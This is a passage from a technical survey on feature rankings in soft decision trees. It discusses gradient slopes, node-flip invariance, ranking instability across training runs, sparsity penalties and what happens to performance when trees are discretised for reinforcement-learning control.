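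The slope can't be used to rank features in a hard tree. A tiny change in a feature leaves almost every input on the same side of every test, so the slope is zero except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist. As the gates of the example tree get steeper, the slope of feature 2 for the input (1, −0.5, 2) falls from 0.45 at β = 1 to 0.14 at β = 10 and less than 10⁻¹⁸ at β = 100. For the average input, which lies on all three boundaries, it grows from 0.37 to 3.7 and then to 37. The same problem arises in a soft tree that predicts from its most probable leaf, because the prediction stays constant until another leaf becomes the most probable.

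Large enough steps still work in a hard tree, since some of them cross a boundary. One can also take slopes with respect to something other than the features. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) gives every feature a dial between 0 and 1. At 0, the tree ignores the feature's value and splits the input between the branches in the same proportions as the training data. At 1, it uses the value in full. The output varies smoothly with the dials, so it has a useful slope even in a hard tree. But the method assumes that each test uses only one feature. At an oblique node, several dials would act on the same test, and one would first have to define what using half of a weighted sum means.

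### Every node takes part

The sum in the slope formula includes every internal node, whichever path the input mostly follows. Frosst and Hinton chose to predict from a single leaf because explaining an averaged prediction "involves the filters at all of the nodes". Sigmoid gates allow no exceptions, since a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* argues that a few probable routes usually dominate the output, because a route's probability is the product of several gate probabilities and quickly becomes negligible. This holds only if the gates are steep enough. In a tree with eight levels of internal nodes, if every gate gives its likelier branch a probability of 0.99, the most probable leaf has a path probability of 0.92. If every gate gives it 0.82, as the root of the example tree does for the input (1,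 −0.5, 2), the most probable leaf has a path probability of only 0.20, and it takes 66 of the 256 leaves to account for 90% of the probability.

The slope formula is better than path probability alone for shortening the explanation, because it also shows which nodes can be left out. For that same input, the left child of the example tree has a path probability of 18% but contributes less than 0.00001 to any feature's slope.

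Hazimeh and colleagues remove the excess nodes by replacing the sigmoid gate with a curve that reaches exactly 0 and 1 at a finite distance from the boundary, so an input never enters most of the tree. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, the average number of leaves that an input reached fell quickly to about one during training, provided the curve was steep enough. Accuracy did not suffer, as each kind of gate did better on seven of 23 datasets and they tied on the other nine. A person can follow the path of an input that reaches only one leaf, but the output's slope at that input is exactly zero for every feature, so it can't be used to rank them.

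In a paper on bridge maintenance, Moayyedi and Yang compared hard and soft trees. On their artificial data with four classes, a tree with one feature per test classified 57.1% of the test examples correctly, a hard oblique tree 59.8%, a soft tree 90.4% and a neural network 97.8%. They consider the two hard trees easy to inspect and say that the soft tree and the network offer "little to none" of this quality. This comparison isn't quite fair to soft gates, because the hard trees had at most 15 internal nodes and the soft tree had 63, and 63 weighted sums would not be easy to read even with hard gates. Moayyedi and Yang also trained a tree with 63 internal nodes while gradually lowering the temperature, then froze it into a hard tree, which scored 91.8%. Most of the advantage in accuracy therefore came from the tree's size and training, and the final classifier did not need soft gates.

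Their main application shows how few of the nodes may matter. They trained a soft tree with 1,023 internal nodes to choose yearly maintenance for steel bridge girders, based on the shares of the girders in each of four conditions. After training they froze the tree and pruned it. Their method removes nodes whose weights are close to zero, parts of the tree that no input can reach, and nodes whose two leaves give the same answer. These are the cases in which the weight, the path probability or the difference between the branches is zero, so each removes a term that contributes nothing. A single node remained:

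repair if 5.72 · s₁ − 0.663 · s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0, otherwise do routine maintenance

where s₁ is the share in the best condition and s₂ the share in the second best. In simulations this rule cost 1,594 units per girder element over the bridge's lifetime, compared with 1,577 for the full soft tree and 1,541 for a neural network.

Even one node is easy to misread. Moayyedi and Yang infer from the rule that maintenance may be enough when the best condition is more common than the second best. But with 60% in the best condition and 20% in the second best, the sum is −0.58 and the rule calls for repair. Because the shares can't add up to more than 1, the rule always switches from repair to maintenance when s₁ is between 68% and 71%, whatever s₂ is. That switching point depends more on the bias than on how the two weights compare. Interpreting any slope also requires assuming that one feature can change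 while the others stay fixed. Here the four shares always add up to 1, so no bridge can have a larger s₁ and the same values for the other three.

### When the gates don't see the raw features

So far, each weight has belonged to a feature that a person measured. Some designs transform the features before they reach the gate. Suppose a layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and a node then has a weight of 3 on each. The two weights tie, but

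3h₁ + 3h₂ = 6x₁

so x₂ has no influence on the node at all. When the layer is linear, one can multiply it out like this to recover weights for the raw features. Ding and colleagues do so for a design in which one tree builds new features for a second tree. The first tree builds them differently at each of its leaves, so one node of the second tree corresponds to several sets of raw weights.

Shamir describes a variant of the soft tree with a short-term memory. Every node has an extra linear layer at its input and also receives the outputs of its parent and grandparent. If the parent's output is its gate value, and m is the weight that the child gives it, then with β = 1 the child's sum responds to feature j by

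w_child,j + m · g_parent(1 − g_parent) · w_parent,j

A feature with a weight of 0 at the child can therefore move the child's gate through the parent, by an amount that changes from input to input, so no fixed list of weights describes such a node. The slope of the whole tree can still be computed by following the change through each step, but a figure that prints the largest gate weights next to feature names would mislabel the weights. On each of Shamir's seven clinical datasets, the variant had the same AUC as the plain soft tree to two decimal places, so there was no gain there to offset the loss of interpretability.

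Moayyedi and Yang note that their trees can also take their input from other neural-network layers, and that interpreting the gates' inputs would then require separate methods. For the bridges, they fed the four shares directly into the tree.

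## Whether another training run gives the same ranking

Training the same soft tree twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, produces different node weights. The two trees may still classify the same way, because many sets of weights produce identical predictions. Before concluding that retraining has changed what the tree does, one has to separate weight differences that change its predictions from those that don't.

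### Different weights, same predictions

As the example tree showed, swapping a node's two branches and reversing the signs of its weights and bias leaves every prediction unchanged. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Differentiable Tree Ensembles* (Kanoh and Sugiyama, 2024) calls this subtree flip invariance. Each internal node can be flipped independently, so a tree with D levels of internal nodes has 2^(2^D − 1) equivalent versions. The example tree, with three internal nodes, has 8, and a tree with eight levels has about 6 × 10⁷⁶.

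For the input (1, −0.5, 2), explanation I adds the weights of the root and the right child. The eight versions of the tree give four different answers.

| Flipped nodes on the path | Explanation I |
|---|---|
| None | (3, 4, 0) |
| Right child | (1, −2, 0) |
| Root | (−1, 2, 0) |
| Both | (−3, −4, 0) |

Sorting by value puts feature 3 first in the last row, although neither node on the path uses it. Sorting by absolute size works here because it puts feature 2 first in every row, but it doesn't always work. If the right child's weights were (2, 2.5, 0), the sum would be (4, 3.5, 0) before the flip and (0, −1.5, 0) after it, so the top feature would change from feature 1 to feature 2.

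Flips do not affect rankings from methods that take absolute values at each node before adding, count significant coefficients, or use the slope of the output. They can change rankings from Explanations I and II and from Stepišnik and Kocev's formula as printed.

Averaging signed weights over many runs makes the problem worse because positive and negative weights can cancel. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, training is equally likely to produce each version of the tree, and the four rows above average to (0, 0, 0). To keep the signs, an analyst can flip nodes before averaging so that the right branch always has the higher average output for the class of interest.

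Kanoh and Sugiyama's experiments suggest that differences in form account for much of the distance between real training runs. On 16 datasets, they trained pairs of ensembles, each with 256 soft trees, using different starting weights and a different order of the data. They then mixed the parameters of the two ensembles in various proportions and measured how far accuracy fell below the level expected from the two originals. With trees of depth 2, the largest drop averaged 6.8 percentage points. It shrank to 0.8 points when they first paired up similar trees, and to 0.5 when they also flipped nodes to match. The result is less reassuring for someone comparing two single deep trees, because a tree in an ensemble of 256 has many possible partners, and the drop was larger with deeper trees and with fewer trees.

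Absolute values handle sign flips, but not every other way of rewriting a tree. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) uses the example of a class that is 1 only when two fair coins both land heads. A tree can test either coin at the root, then test the other if the first lands heads. Both trees are always right, and so is an oblique tree with a single node that counts the heads.

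| Tree | Share of the decrease in impurity (coin 1, coin 2) | Weight shares × fraction of data (coin 1, coin 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin 1 at the root | 0.33, 0.67 | 1, 0.5 |
| Coin 2 at the root | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.5, 1 |
| One node: coin 1 + coin 2 > 1.5 | no single correct division | 0.5, 0.5 |

In each of the first two trees, the two scores rank the coins in opposite orders, and both rankings reverse when the coins swap places. The same swap is possible in a soft tree. If the rightmost leaf predicts class 1 and all the others predict class 0, the output is the root's gate multiplied by the right child's gate, so swapping the gates does not change it. The slope of the output also stays the same, because it depends only on the predictions.

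*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* also shows the problem outside the coin example. It fitted three equivalent trees to data with 12 features, changing only the random seed. Each feature's impurity-based importance varied widely between the trees, and some useful features scored almost as low as irrelevant ones. Averaging over many good trees doesn't necessarily remove this distortion. Marques-Silva (2025) notes in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that equivalent trees can make up a significant fraction of all near-optimal trees, so a function that many trees represent may be counted many times in the average.

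### The LunarLander experiments of 2020

Ding and colleagues tested whether soft trees give the same importances when trained again. They trained three soft trees of depth 5 to imitate a hand-written controller for LunarLander, a simulation in which a program lands a spacecraft using eight measurements. The trees were trained with the same settings for 80 passes through the data, and reached test accuracies of 95.88%, 97.93% and 97.79%. The researchers then computed explanations I, II and III for each tree on the same recorded landing by the controller. All three explanations differed considerably between the trees.

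They judged these differences by eye, from plots of the importances over the course of the landing. They report no rank correlation and no count of how often the same feature came first. They also drew the trees from four runs side by side and compared them by eye.

Flips alone could make the plots of explanations I and II look different, because both explanations keep the signs of the weights. But flips can't account for the differences in explanation III, which is the slope of the output, so the three trees behaved differently, though perhaps not by much. Assuming they shared a test set, any two of them chose different actions in at most 6.33% of the test cases, since at least one tree must be wrong whenever two disagree. Slopes can vary much more than actions, especially when most gates are nearly hard, as they were here. A small shift in a steep gate's boundary hardly changes the actions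 but can change the slope at a nearby input many times over.

Ding and colleagues measured the distance between two trees' normalised weight vectors. For each node in one tree, they found the node in the other tree with the most similar weights and added up the absolute differences between the two nodes' weights. They averaged these sums over the nodes, repeated the procedure starting from the other tree, and took the mean of the two averages. A distance of 0 means that every node in each tree has a node with identical normalised weights in the other.

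| Soft trees | Distance to another run | Distance to random trees | Distance to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole), depth 3 | 0.21 | 0.90 | not measured |
| LunarLander, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Different runs were thus much more alike than random trees on CartPole, and moderately more alike on LunarLander. But flips affect this distance too. If we divide each node's weights by the sum of their absolute values, the example tree and its version with a flipped right child are 0.47 apart, although they make identical predictions. One flipped node counts for more in a tree of three nodes than among the 15 of a LunarLander tree, but separate runs may well differ in the orientation of many nodes. Part of the 0.50 may therefore reflect no difference in behaviour. The distance can also miss real differences because it ignores position, so the root of one tree can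 be matched with a node at the bottom of the other.

In another test, the importances also changed with the depth of the tree. Trees of depth 3, 5 and 7 had accuracies of 87.35%, 95.23% and 97.50%. However, each tree controlled its own landing, so the trees differed in the situations they encountered as well as in depth.

One likely source of instability is that gradient descent trains all the nodes at once. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, note that a small change near the root alters which inputs the lower nodes handle. They instead train one node at a time, keeping the nodes above it fixed and adding each new node at the leaf that differs most from the teacher. In their tests on a heat pump controller, this removed the sudden disruptions during training. They compared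 how well the finished trees controlled the heating, but not whether repeated runs produced the same weights. Fixing the root early can't make rankings repeatable if the root itself differs between runs.

### How stable are rankings in newer studies?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measure stability more precisely, but mostly for other kinds of model. For soft trees, Yang reports how concentrated the node weights are, averaged over five random seeds, but not whether the same features rank highest in each run.

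Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict from 47 features whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air rather than by land or sea. They repeated the training 20 times, ranked the features each time with SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, and compared all 190 pairs of runs for each model. Logistic regression gave the most stable full rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for two ensembles of trees.

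The results were different when they compared only the top five features. They divided the number of features in both top fives by the number in at least one, which gives 1 for identical sets, 0.67 if the sets share four features and 0.43 if they share three. The tree ensembles averaged 0.80 and 0.76, the highest of all the models, whereas the baseline neural network scored 0.38. The ensembles' correlations over the full ranking were lower because many features had almost no importance and their order was mostly noise. A single correlation over all the features can therefore understate how stable the top of a ranking is.

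A high correlation between two rankings can overstate how well they agree on the top features. When Balfaqih and Arief compared different models, with accuracies from 83.3% to 86.8%, the correlations between their average rankings were 0.83 to 0.98. But the top fives overlapped by only 0.44 on average, and one pair of models shared only one top-five feature. The models agreed mainly on which features hardly matter. Each training run also used a new split of the data, so these figures combine the effects of the random seed and the sample.

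*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the best tree for a dataset with many others that are nearly as good. It ranks features by how much worse the trees become when a feature is unavailable, using the single best tree, the best 100 or the best 10,000. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0.7 when 85% of the pairs of features are in the same order. Against the ranking from 10,000 trees, the ranking from the best tree reached 0.7 on only five datasets, and the ranking from 100 trees reached it on 17. The top of the ranking was again more stable. Even for the single best tree, the top fives overlapped by at least 0.8 on 19 datasets.

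Trees can also be fairly repeatable. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model that builds a small tree for each feature to determine how that feature's effect depends on the others. Across five refits, each on 80% of the data, 71% of the features had trees with the same features in the same places, including those whose trees never split. When a split recurred, its threshold typically moved by only 0.08 standard deviations. These trees test one feature per node and have at most two levels, so they have far fewer ways to differ than a soft tree with dozens of weights at every node.

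*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, however well the model is trained. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model, stable if it survives retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. If two features are interchangeable, some training runs may rely more on one and some on the other. A faithful ranking that orders the two then has to change between runs, so it can't be stable. Declaring a tie would avoid the change, but the ranking would no longer be complete. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

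The proposed remedy is to train many models and average their importance scores. The number of models needed to order two features is about

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between their scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from run to run. If Δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.15, the formula gives 25 models. With bell-shaped variation, a single run would put the two features in the wrong order 37% of the time, and an average of 25 runs about 5% of the time. If the features are truly interchangeable, Δ is 0 and no number of runs is enough, so the honest result is a tie.

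The paper averages SHAP scores, but weight-based scores can be averaged the same way, provided that flips don't change them. The averaged ranking describes what a training method tends to produce, which may differ from the ranking for any one tree.

### Explaining the tree and explaining its teacher

Ding and colleagues concluded from their experiments that imitation by trees is not suitable for interpreting the original controller, because of the instability and the accuracy their trees lost in discretisation. The instability is a good reason for caution about the controller, because if three imitators give three different rankings, at most one can be the controller's own. Each ranking could still be correct for its own tree, so this objection doesn't apply to someone who uses the tree instead of the controller to land the spacecraft.

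The distances in the LunarLander experiment support the same conclusion. The trees were 0.50 from one another but 0.84 from the controller, not much closer than the 0.92 for random trees. In one of the designs where a first tree builds features for a second, the controller was slightly further away than random trees, at 0.86 against 0.83. One therefore can't treat an imitator's node weights as a copy of the controller's rules. The imitator may still represent the controller's behaviour accurately, because equivalent trees can have very different weights.

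Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by going back to the teacher network. This was VGG16, an image classifier, which they adapted to 16 classes such as goldfish, airliner and Siberian husky. Its earlier layers turn an image into 8,192 numbers, which its final layers use to choose a class. They trained a hard oblique tree to do the job of the final layers, with the 8,192 numbers as its features. An L1 penalty pushed most of the tree's weights to zero.

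| Classifier | Features used | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Most accurate tree | 4,423 | 7.62% |
| Tree chosen as the imitator | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Smaller tree with one leaf per class | 408 | 9.56% |

The tree Hada and colleagues chose was almost as accurate as the network while using a sixth of its features. That alone doesn't show which features the network uses, so they blocked all the features the tree had not selected and had the network's final layers classify the images from the remaining 1,366. The network classified as well as before. They show this in a chart that compares its predictions with and without the blocked features, but give no error rate. They found nearly the same result with a smaller network for handwritten digits, where the tree had selected 505 of 800 features.

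This experiment shows that the selected features are enough for the network, but not that the network ignores the others when they are available, or that the tree's largest weights belong to the features the network relies on most. Hada and colleagues suspect that the network has many redundant features. If so, a different set of 1,366 might work equally well. Their control experiments don't include a random set of the same size, which would show how much the tree's selection contributed.

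They did check whether the choice of features reflects something about the network. They mixed all 8,192 features so that each new feature contained a little of every old one and no information was lost. Without the penalty, the tree's error stayed the same. With a penalty strong enough to reduce the tree to 335 features, the error rose to 11.3%, compared with 9.56% for the tree that used 408 of the original features. The network therefore seems to store information about each class in small groups of features, which a sparse tree can pick out.

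Hada and colleagues also trained trees from five random starting points and got very similar results. They don't report how many of the selected features the five trees had in common, and they acknowledge that redundant features could lead to very different trees. They argue that this doesn't undermine a finding they have confirmed on the network itself. They accept the general objection that interpreting a tree trained to imitate a network only explains the tree, and that it is risky to assume the network uses a feature because the tree does.

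The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ding and colleagues compared imitators and found that their weights and importances differ. Hada and colleagues tested one imitator's selected features on the teacher, which can succeed even if another imitator would have selected different features. A similar test was possible on LunarLander. One could replace each of the eight measurements in turn with its average and count how often the controller's action changes. If a tree's ranking matched these counts, it would be evidence about the controller, however the other two trees ranked the measurements.

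## Trees made to depend on few features per node

A node that spreads its weight over 64 pixels is hard to interpret, even if the pixels are ranked. If training left each node with only one or two large weights, a reader could replace the long sum with a short rule. Researchers have tried this by penalising scattered weights during training, or by deleting all but the largest weight at each node afterwards. Deleting weights also tests the ranking, because a tree reduced to its top-ranked features should still classify well if the other features hardly mattered.

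### Pushing weights to zero

The usual tool is an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values, which pulls each weight towards zero with strength λ, however small the weight is. The pull of an L2 penalty is 2λ times the weight, so at a weight of 0.01 it is only 0.02λ. An L1 penalty can therefore bring a weight to exactly zero and keep it there, as long as a small move away from zero would reduce the error by less than it increases the penalty.

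Ordinary gradient descent rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, because its steps overshoot. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, object that L1 penalties leave many tiny weights, which a faithful rule still has to include. *NSOTree* (2023), which uses oblique trees to predict the time until an event, found that adding the penalty directly made training unstable. It instead uses soft-thresholding, which shrinks every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets weights smaller in size than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.1, weights of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.05 become 0.7, −0.2 and 0. The training method of Hada and colleagues can set all of a node's weights to zero, which makes the node redundant.

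A tree that uses few features at each node can still use many overall. With one pixel at each of 63 nodes, for example, it can use 63 different pixels. *On multivariate randomized classification trees* (2021) calls using few features per node local sparsity and using few features across the whole tree global sparsity. It uses an L1 penalty for local sparsity. For global sparsity, it penalises each feature's largest absolute weight across the tree, so using a feature again at another node adds to this penalty only if the new weight is larger in absolute value.

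### The effective number of features

To measure how concentrated a node's weights are, Yang converts the weight shares ρ into an effective number of features:

N = 1 / (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_d²)

If k features have equal shares and the rest have none, N is k. In the example tree, the root has shares of 0.667 and 0.333, so N = 1/(0.444 + 0.111) = 1.8. The left child, where one feature has 0.909 of the weight, has 1.2 effective features, and the right child has 1.6.

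Yang's new penalty rewards concentration directly. It rescales the sum of squared shares to run from 0, when all features have equal shares, to 1, when one feature has all the weight:

C = (Σρⱼ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Training then adds λ(1 − average C) to the error. In the example tree, C is 0.33 for the root and 0.75 for the left child. Like the shares, C doesn't change when a node is rescaled, so this penalty, unlike L1 and L2, doesn't tend to flatten the gates.

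The penalty enlarges a weight if the feature's share is greater than Σρⱼ² and shrinks it if the share is smaller. At the root of the example, where this sum is 0.556, feature 1 would gain weight and feature 2 would lose it. Early differences in weight therefore tend to grow. If a dataset contains two near-copies of a feature, the copy that starts with slightly more weight can end up with nearly all of it, and which copy that is may depend more on the random seed than on the data.

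### What the penalty achieved

Yang compared four versions of the same soft tree on the Wine and Digits datasets, over five random seeds. Wine has 178 wines, 13 measurements and three classes, and Digits has 1,797 images of 64 pixels and ten classes. Yang held out a fifth of each dataset for testing. The trees had 7 internal nodes for Wine and 63 for Digits.

| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
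|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The concentration penalty clearly concentrated the weights on fewer features, as intended. On Wine, it made about two extra errors among the 36 test wines in each run. On Digits, it raised accuracy from 92.3% with no penalty to 94.6%, but L1 and L2 raised it further, and L2 did so while leaving the weights almost as scattered as before. The gain is therefore no evidence that concentration itself helps. The differences are also small, since 0.3 points on Digits is about one test image, and Yang ran no significance tests.

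The comparison also depends on how strong each penalty was. Yang set λ to 5 on Wine and 0.1 on Digits for the concentration penalty, but to 0.1 on both datasets for L1 and L2. Because Yang's L1 penalty is an average over all 4,032 node weights of a Digits tree, its gradient on each weight was only about 0.000025. A stronger L1 penalty might have produced much more concentrated nodes, but nobody has measured how accurate those trees would be.

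The average of 9.06 effective features on Digits also conceals large differences between nodes. C averaged 0.66, and a node with that value has only 1.5 effective features. Both averages can be correct only if some nodes spread their weight over the equivalent of 24 pixels or more. A path through such a tree may therefore include several nodes that are easy to summarise and one that is not.

Yang also used the penalty in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In the reported runs, the effective number of features fell from 2.94 to 1.62 on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and from 9.46 to 1.96 on the small version of Pac-Man. The success rate stayed at 100% in both. Yang ran only two seeds per game and describes this evidence as preliminary.

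These experiments measure how the weights are distributed, and Yang leaves to future work whether a rule using only the top feature would behave like the full node. On Wine, the top feature held 0.78 of the weight on average. Suppose a node gives its top feature exactly this share and divides the remaining 0.22 equally among the other twelve, with no bias and with uncorrelated, bell-shaped features. Dropping those twelve would send about 3% of the inputs down the other branch, or 9% if the twelve rose and fell together. Each path has three tests, so these differences can accumulate.

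### Keeping only the top feature

Discretisation carries out the replacement that Yang left untested. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees to control simulated systems and then converted them as follows:

1. At each node, keep only the feature with the largest weight.
2. Divide the node's threshold by that weight, so that the test compares the raw feature with a number.
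3. Replace the gate with a hard test.
4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

The credit node 0.8 × balance + 0.6 × age − 0.5 > 0 becomes balance > 0.625, where balance is measured in standard deviations from the average. For an applicant with a balance of 0.5 and an age of 1, the sum is 0.5, so the original gate gives more weight to the right branch, but the new test sends them left.

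The conversion goes wrong by more if the features aren't centred. In euros and years, the same node has its largest weight, 0.05, on age and a threshold of 4.1, so the new test is age > 82. Dropping a term is the same as setting its feature to 0, which is the average for a standardised balance but means an empty account when the balance is in euros. The old threshold no longer fits because it was learned for the full sum.

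Signs cause a further problem. Like Ding and colleagues, Silva and colleagues write the first step without absolute values, whereas Paleja and colleagues describe it with them and point out that a negative weight reverses the inequality. A soft tree for CartPole in Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, shows that the difference matters. The sum at its root is

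−1.14 × cart position − 0.30 × cart velocity + 0.94 × pole angle + 0.11 × pole velocity + 0.99

If discretisation uses absolute values, it keeps the cart's position. Otherwise, it keeps the pole's angle and tests whether the angle is greater than −1.05. If the angle is in radians, this test is always true, because an attempt ends once the pole leans more than 12 degrees, or about 0.21 radians.

The weights at this root are also a poor guide to which features matter for the task. Cart position has the largest weight, but Marton and colleagues note that a controller can balance the pole perfectly without it. Pole velocity has the smallest, yet it is the root feature of a successful single-feature tree they trained for the same task.

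### How much performance survives

Silva and colleagues tested discretisation on four tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, a simulation in which drones track wildfires, and a combat exercise from the video game StarCraft II. Ding and colleagues applied the same procedure in 2020 to trees trained to imitate a controller, and Marton and colleagues repeated the test with trees trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better.

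| Study | Task | Soft tree | Discretised tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 499.5 |
| Silva and colleagues | LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 |
| Silva and colleagues | Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| Silva and colleagues | StarCraft II | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | CartPole, depth 3 | 500 | 42.5 |
| Ding and colleagues | LunarLander, depth 7 | 194.2 | −233.4 |
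| Marton and colleagues | CartPole | 500 | 128 |
| Marton and colleagues | LunarLander | −124 | −221 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 |
| Marton and colleagues | DistShift, a grid maze | 0.954 | 0.932 |

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) cites Silva and colleagues as showing that discretisation need not reduce quality. That is true of their CartPole tree, but their LunarLander tree's score went from good to bad when it was discretised.

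Ding and colleagues also measured how often their trees chose the same action as the controller. On CartPole, the soft tree of depth 3 agreed with the controller 94.5% of the time. Discretising it reduced agreement to 50.0%, no better than random guessing between the two actions. Agreement fell to 49.7% for the discretised tree of depth 2 and 50.1% for the one of depth 4.

Discretising a soft tree can therefore give very different results on the same task. Even within the study by Marton and colleagues, the discretised CartPole tree earned 128 after training with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 11 after training with another, although the soft tree earned the full 500 both times. A successful conversion doesn't show that another tree trained for the same task will also convert well.

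Discretisation produces a tree that people can use. Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a discretised CartPole tree, a list of rules and a simplified neural network, and asked them to work out which action each would choose in five situations. The participants rated the tree and the list as easier to understand than the network and worked through them faster. The researchers don't report how often the answers were right, and they didn't test the soft tree or a ranking of its weights. For CartPole the soft and discretised trees performed almost equally well, but someone reading the discretised LunarLander tree would be studying a much worse policy than that of the soft tree, which scored 97.9.

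### Why a failure doesn't identify its cause

If performance collapses after discretisation, the soft tree must have relied on something that discretisation removed or changed. This may have been the smaller weights, the threshold that suited the full sum, the soft gates or the probabilities at the leaves. Discretisation changes all of them at once, so the collapse doesn't show which was responsible.

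The smaller weights are a plausible cause on CartPole. Ding and colleagues quote a simple rule for the task: push right if 3 × angle + angular velocity > 0. Suppose the angle and velocity are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.4. Keeping only the angle, which has the larger weight, would then change the action in 39% of situations, compared with 11% for keeping only the velocity. Choosing by raw weight is partly at fault here, because the velocity contributes more to the sum.

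Ding and colleagues also tested a design in which one tree builds features for a second. Discretisation left the second tree with one feature per node, but each feature was still a weighted sum of measurements. On CartPole, discretisation lowered this design's agreement only from 95.4% to 83.8%, and it still earned a reward of 497.8. This suggests that combining measurements was important, though the two designs differ in other ways too.

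In a pendulum task used by Paleja and colleagues, a soft tree with one node and two leaves, each with a fixed force, earned the maximum score of 1,000. After discretisation it earned 5. The loss of softness is a plausible cause, because a soft gate can produce any force between the two, while a hard test can only choose one of them. But discretisation also removed three of the node's four features. Giving the leaves linear formulas, so that the force could still vary after discretisation, raised the score only to 84. The fixed forces therefore do not fully explain the drop, and the missing features, the old threshold and the hard test remain possible causes.

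Converting a tree in stages would show how much each change affects performance. One could first harden the gates and keep all the weights, then drop the smaller weights, and finally fit new thresholds, measuring performance after each stage. Moayyedi and Yang's frozen trees illustrate the first stage, and they lost almost no accuracy if training had gradually made the gates steep. None of the three studies in the table reports these stages for its ordinary soft trees.

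A collapse also doesn't prove that the task requires many features per node. Paleja and colleagues trained a pendulum tree with one hard, single-feature test and a linear formula at each leaf. It earned 1,000, while the discretised tree of the same form earned 84. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, nearly solved CartPole with a single-feature tree with only four leaves. Single-feature tests were therefore adequate for both tasks when the tree's parameters weren't carried over from a soft tree.

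### Training with one feature from the start

These successes suggest making the tree simple during training instead of afterwards. Paleja and colleagues use one feature and a hard test at each node for every prediction, even during training. To allow gradient descent, they calculate the gradients as if these choices had been soft. Marton and colleagues use a similar method, and their trees scored 500 on CartPole, −57 on LunarLander and −323 on Pendulum, about as well as their soft trees or better. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) first applies entmax, a function that turns the features' scores into shares and sets the lowest to exactly zero, and then also keeps one feature per node.

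The simpler tests can require a larger tree. Paleja and colleagues needed 32 leaves with fixed outputs to score 984 on the pendulum task, where the soft tree had scored 1,000 with two leaves.

A single node of such a tree is easy to interpret. Any scores that training assigned to the unselected features do not affect predictions, so ranking those scores would not explain a prediction. A ranking for the whole tree still depends on how one combines the nodes.

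### Zero and nearly zero

If a feature's weight at a node is exactly zero, changing that feature alone never changes the node's sum. The feature may still affect the output through other nodes, or through leaf formulas like those in some of Paleja and colleagues' trees.

A small weight gives no such guarantee, because the feature may have a wide range, or many small terms may have the same sign and add up. One of Yang's measures counts a weight as negligible if it is at most 5% of the largest weight at its node, but twenty such weights can together match the largest one.

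If the features have known limits, one can calculate when the small terms can't change which branch is more likely. Yang scaled the pixels in Digits to lie between −1 and 1, so the terms that a reader drops can't shift the sum by more than their total absolute weight. Suppose a node has no bias, a weight of 0.7 on one pixel and a total absolute weight of 0.3 on all the others. The others can change which branch is more likely only when the first pixel is between about −0.43 and 0.43, and how often they do depends on the images that reach the node.

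## Testing a ranking by perturbation and ablation

Experiments can show whether a tree depends on the features with the largest node weights. Perturbation changes a feature's values while the trained tree stays fixed. Ablation removes the feature or its weights, either from the trained tree or before training a new one. Different versions of each method can give different results for the same feature.

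The two sensors from the discussion of suppressors, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, make a good test case. Suppose the signal s and the disturbance d are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the class is positive whenever s is above 0. A node that tests whether x₁ − x₂ > 0 then has 100% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy after each kind of interference.

| Test | Applied to x₁ | Applied to x₂ |
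|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sensor's readings | 50% | 70% |
| Shuffle them only among inputs with similar readings on the other sensor | 50% | 67% |
| Replace every reading with the average | 50% | 75% |
| Reverse the sign of the sensor's weight | 35% | 65% |
| Remove the sensor and train again | 50% | 75% |

Accuracy falls in every test of x₂, although x₂ has no association with the class. The first four tests correctly show that the node relies on x₂, and the last shows that a new classifier would also be less accurate without it. These results do not mean that a high reading on the second sensor indicates either class.

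### Shuffling one feature

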